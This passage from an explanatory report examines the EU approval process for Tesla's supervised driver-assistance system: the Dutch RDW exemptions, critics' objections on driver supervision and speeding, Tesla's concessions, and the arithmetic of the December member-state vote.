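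Tesla argued that FSD could not comply because its neural network chooses a path by weighing probabilities, while the regulation is written for software that follows fixed rules. It also argued that some of the restrictions make a system so inconvenient that people will not use it and will lose its safety benefit. The second argument applies the crash-record standard to regulation, and it depends on FSD actually preventing crashes.

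Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on type approval, allows exemptions for new technology. A national authority may provisionally approve a system that conflicts with existing rules if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval applies only in that country at first, though other member states may recognise it. Before it can apply across the EU, member states must vote on it in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, and the European Commission must then authorise it. Ford's BlueCruise also reached European motorways through Article 39, according to RDW.

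The legal test is equivalence, so Tesla did not have to prove that FSD saves lives. The IIHS suspects that the systems already on sale prevent no crashes beyond those that emergency braking prevents. If that is right, a new system that also prevents no additional crashes could still pass.

### Five exemptions

Tesla asked for five exemptions, and the first three concern supervision.

| Request | What FSD may do | Main concern |
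|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start manoeuvres itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, if the camera can see the driver | Supervision |
| 2 | Do the same on all other roads | Supervision |
| 3 | Start a manoeuvre even if the car has just found the driver disengaged | Supervision |
| 4 | Corner harder than the regulation allows | Handling |
| 5 | Drive faster than the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | Speed |

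The third request is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a supervised system, because the driver most needs to be watching during a manoeuvre. But if a lane is closing and the driver glances at the screen, a car that does not change lanes may have to stop in front of the barrier.

Tesla supported this request mainly with its finding that few lane changes followed a warning to the driver. This shows that the car would seldom use the exemption, but it does not show that using it is safe. Assessing safety requires the collision rate in lane changes that did follow a warning. Tesla's sample contains about 13 million of these, enough to reveal a large increase in collisions, but the main evidence Tesla lists for the request does not separate them from other lane changes.

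The evidence for the fourth request has a similar gap. FSD cornered at 3 m/s² or more 55 to 75 percent less often than people driving Teslas manually. If it corners gently anyway, the exemption matters only in rare cases, such as a sharp swerve, and an overall rate is little help in judging those.

For the fifth, Tesla took 708 random samples of European driving in which FSD had exceeded the detected limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This is good evidence that the car follows the flow of traffic, but where most drivers are speeding, the car will speed too. Traficom describes a narrower purpose, to let the car base its speed on other traffic when it has misread the limit or is unsure of it.

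### The Dutch approval

RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of work. RDW said in June that its own tests took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) driven with FSD in Europe, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

That distance is too short to establish a crash rate, since European Tesla owners driving manually would have had only one or two collisions over it. RDW's conclusion must therefore rest mostly on how the car performed in tests and on how it monitors the driver. In April, RDW said that strict monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it claimed only that FSD was at least as safe as the others. RDW did not explain the change, but the later wording is closer to what Article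 39 requires.

In the European version, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If not, the car warns the driver, and it temporarily disables the system if the driver keeps ignoring the road. RDW reasons that this monitoring makes up for letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. The Swedish test-track study gives that reasoning some support, since requiring hands on the wheel made no visible difference to crashes. But monitoring eyes and hands would not have caught the drivers in that study who crashed while watching the road.

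In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had sent European regulators misleading statistics. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, replied that Tesla's safety claim was open to doubt but had played no part in RDW's assessment, according to Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). RDW also denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

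Under this defence, the flaws in Tesla's advertising do not undermine the approval, but the approval also does not endorse the claim that FSD is several times safer than a human driver. As Popa (2026) points out in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, the Dutch file is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight RDW gave its comparison of Teslas with and without FSD. RDW says it cannot always release the commercially sensitive information that manufacturers give it.

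RDW has also said that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, since their software and functions differ. This partly answers anyone who cites the American investigations into how FSD handles red lights and poor visibility. But it applies equally to the American collision record, which supplies nearly all the crash evidence in Tesla's safety case. If the versions differ too much for the investigations to apply in Europe, Tesla cannot rely on the collision record there without showing that the differences don't matter.

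### The case against approval

ETSC made the fullest public case against the approval. In an April article, it argues that the more capable a system appears, the less well drivers supervise it, and that driver monitoring can "blunt this effect" but not eliminate it. By this reasoning, a system that handles city streets would be riskier to supervise than one that only keeps to a motorway lane, even if its software made fewer mistakes.

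The experiments and road studies support the direction of the effect in this argument more than its size. Crashes can still fall as supervision gets worse, if the system's errors fall faster than supervision declines. ETSC also cites research that found no benefit from partial automation, but those studies covered older hands-on systems and provide little evidence about FSD. ETSC's better point is that nobody had shown how European owners would behave after months with the system. It asked other countries to wait for safety evidence from Dutch roads, which would have made the Netherlands a trial for the rest of the EU.

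It also objected to the procedure, because the committee meets in private and campaigners and outside experts have no formal way to take part. Article 40 of the same regulation requires the Commission to bring the general rules into line with any exemption it authorises. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the exempted technology. The United Kingdom and Japan had already asked in Geneva for a pause in work on the UN rules, to gain experience with the systems currently allowed.

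Europe also has no equivalent of the NTSB, so if a car with FSD or BlueCruise kills someone there, no independent European body is responsible for working out what the driver and the car were each doing. ETSC wanted the vote postponed until the questions raised in America had public answers.

Six days after the approval, ETSC sent RDW nine questions. RDW does not appear to have answered them one by one, but its April and June statements address some of the same issues. The table compares the main points of ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) with those statements.

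| What ETSC asked | What RDW's two statements say |
|---|---|
| What shows a benefit beyond that of compulsory crash-avoidance features? | Correct use contributes to safety; no figures |
| How does the car judge that hands are available, and what if one holds a phone? | Sensors check eyes and hands; nothing on phones |
| How much does hands-free driving slow reactions? | No answer |
| Did RDW test the system at night? | Tests covered "a wide range of conditions"; night is not mentioned |
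| Did RDW take account of the American investigations? | American and European software are not comparable |
| How did RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | Monitoring is continuous and strict; nothing on long use |
| How will RDW monitor safety on the road? | Monthly reports from Tesla |

Tesla's safety case fills one of these gaps, since its fixed-route tests in six European cities included night driving. A more important gap is that RDW has not said whether Tesla's camera can mistake a driver looking at a phone for one watching the road, as Ford's can.

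The questions about reaction times and long use are central to ETSC's case. RDW's tests could show whether the car warns a driver who looks away, but not how an owner behaves after months of use, because no one in Europe had owned a car with the system yet.

### Recognition and resistance

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). By 12 June Belgium and Denmark had accepted it too, and ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of nearly all the remaining states, urging them to get answers before deciding (*Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026).

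The Nordic authorities were more doubtful. Reuters reported that officials in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway had questioned the system's name, how it handles speed limits and how it behaves on ice. The Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026).

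This objection was mainly about a setting called the speed offset, which is separate from the fifth exemption. It let the driver allow FSD to exceed the detected limit by up to 50 percent, or drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h street. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 75 km/h takes 2.25 times the distance needed from 50 km/h. Tesla justified the offset by saying that the car sometimes misreads the limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is driving faster. Tesla could also point out that ordinary cruise control lets people speed. Traficom accepted that drivers can speed in any car, but noted that the offset makes deliberate speeding possible and that speeding is already very common in Finland.

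In its June assessment, the Finnish agency Traficom did not dispute Tesla's claims of a safety benefit, and it said that FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver. But it had still not recognised the approval, because it regarded a driver who monitors the system and intervenes as the main protection against risk, and it wanted to know whether Finnish drivers could actually do this.

Its practical doubts were about how drivers would take back the wheel and how FSD overtakes. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to find it before steering, perhaps while the system is turning it. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that may be harder to grip. On a slippery road, the car could lose stability before the driver had hold of the wheel. FSD also overtakes on two-way roads where bends and hills hide oncoming traffic, although Tesla warns in its manual that the system performs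 less well on sharply curving roads.

A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would not detect any of these problems. An attentive driver could still miss a larger share of errors (*m* in the earlier formula) because the hands have further to travel. Tesla's collision data don't settle the question for Finland either, because they are not adjusted for weather or road surface.

France was among the most vocal critics, mainly over speed and driver monitoring. Loupia's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* (2026) reports that the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused the system in July. In September the government said it would run its own tests. The same month, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) asked the Commission and member states to reject both the speed offset and the function that lets the car set its own maximum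 speed based on the traffic.

### What Tesla changed

Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September to discuss technical details and liability. According to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026), they agreed that the system could drive up to 10 percent above the speed limit. Tesla also offered to replace the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the German ministry considered misleading. In October Bilger backed fast approval across the EU.

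RDW approved the changes on 3 November. Tesla itself had requested them, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The table also includes two changes to supervision that were already in force by early December, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi).

| | Original approval | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
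| Highest speed offset | 50% | 10% |
| When the car restarts | – | Offset returns to zero |
| Other speed functions | – | Off by default |
| Above 130 km/h | Hands-free allowed | Hands on the wheel |
| Attention warnings | – | Earlier |

According to RDW, the new name appears on the car's display, in the manual and in all other information for the driver. But owners probably learn more from what the car lets them do, as the surveys suggested, and it still lets them take their hands off the wheel in a city. The new name may therefore help buyers more than it helps people who already use the system.

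The lower offset makes a larger difference. On a 50 km/h street, the highest setting now allows 55 km/h instead of 75, which reduces the braking distance from 2.25 times to 1.2 times the distance at the limit. With the reset, a driver also has to choose to speed on each trip. The Swedish authority had asked Tesla to remove the ability to exceed the limit altogether, but Tesla did not do so.

The hands-on rule above 130 km/h will apply mostly in Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no speed limit. It does not change hands-free driving in towns, the step that worried ETSC most. RDW said the changes did not require it to amend the approval, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), so the five exemptions were apparently still in place at that point.

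Finland recognised the approval a week later, on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports Traficom's warning that snow, slush, road grime and complex traffic can interfere with the system. The agency acted then partly so that customers could get used to the system before the hardest winter conditions. Treating practice as a safeguard is sensible for learning what the car does on ice, but practice can also make drivers complacent.

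### What moved the governments

On 4 December Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) attributes Tesla's changes to pressure from France, Germany and other countries. France does not appear to have published the results of its own tests.

The governments' stated conditions had little to do with crash rates. Germany asked for a new name and a lower offset, Sweden for an end to speeding, and France for changes on speed and driver monitoring. None is on record as changing its position because of Tesla's collision figures. In October, experts who examined Tesla's methods for Reuters said the company's study gave no evidence for its claim to save lives, but France announced its support two months later.

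The human-factors objections had more effect, but they succeeded only in part. Governments won the changes that engineers could easily write into software, such as a different name, earlier warnings and a hands-on rule at high speed. ETSC's main argument, that people supervise a capable system less and less well, led to no published condition. Tesla does not have to show, for example, that owners are as attentive after six months as in their first week. The concession that received the most attention, on speeding, concerns obeying the law and would have been reasonable even if every driver supervised perfectly.

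The crash record may still have influenced the decision indirectly. By late November, RDW had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). If a Tesla on FSD had killed a pedestrian in Amsterdam that summer, Germany and France would probably have found it much harder to support the system. A clean record makes approval politically possible, but a few months without a serious crash is weak evidence that the system is safer than manual driving.

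Politics also played a part. Reuters described a lobbying campaign by Tesla, which says approval is key to raising its European sales. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, declared support after talking to Elon Musk, before the country had recognised the approval. These contacts are a reason not to treat a government's vote as an independent finding about safety, though they don't show that the decisions were wrong.

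### The vote on 15 December

As of 5 December 2026, the member states had not voted. The committee had discussed the system at two earlier meetings without a vote, and its next meeting had been moved from 1 to 7 December and then to 15 December, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a possible vote. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (The Star, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the date.

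Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of that population. If both had voted against the system, they could have blocked it with Sweden and one other small country, so Tesla had good reason to accept the German and French conditions.

Their support does not guarantee the result. Ten states, including the Netherlands, had approved the system by early November, and Finland and Italy have since brought the total to twelve. If all twelve vote in favour along with Germany and France, the system will have 14 votes, one short of the number required. Finland has said that its recognition does not commit it to voting in favour, according to BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland*. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 percent of the population, so the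 other 18 percent needed to reach the 65 percent threshold must come from smaller states or from Spain and Poland.

The terms could still change. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and the Commission was preparing a draft decision in early December. According to Jakobi, the Commission said in a letter that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

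ETSC has kept up its opposition. On 1 December it published a question-and-answer paper on the approval, illustrated with a picture of the system exceeding a speed limit. Musk said on 3 December that he expected approval that month.

If the vote succeeds, the approval should take effect across the EU about three weeks later, according to Traficom. Tesla will then decide when to switch the system on in each country and in which cars. If the draft fails, the national approvals, including the Dutch one, lapse after six months. Tens of thousands of owners would then lose a system they already use, which governments may be reluctant to cause. Early recognition by individual states therefore made a later refusal harder, and it also provided evidence for the decision.

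### What monitoring will measure

RDW now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones. RDW says the reports cover the system's operation and safety, and that it may investigate further or impose measures on Tesla if they reveal a problem. It does not appear to have published a list of what Tesla must report or a definition of a "relevant" incident.

Monthly reports could reveal a sharp rise in collisions fairly quickly. In the first two months or so, Dutch owners drove about 7 million miles a month in cars equipped with FSD. If they crashed as often as European Tesla owners driving manually, they would have about eight collisions a month, and a doubling would be clear within a month or two. If FSD is four times as safe, as Tesla's figures for September suggest, they would have about two a month, and RDW might need four months of data to be confident that the rate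 had doubled. Deaths are so much rarer that detecting a similar rise in them would take years.

Collision counts alone would not show whether drivers were becoming less attentive. To show that, Tesla would have to report how often the car issues warnings, how long drivers look away and how often owners lose access to the system, along with the miles driven. It would also have to disclose any change to the timing of the warnings, because that can alter the figures by itself.

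France has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and to respond promptly to drivers' feedback. That feedback could reveal misread signs or awkward behaviour at junctions sooner than a crash would, though drivers can report only the errors they notice.
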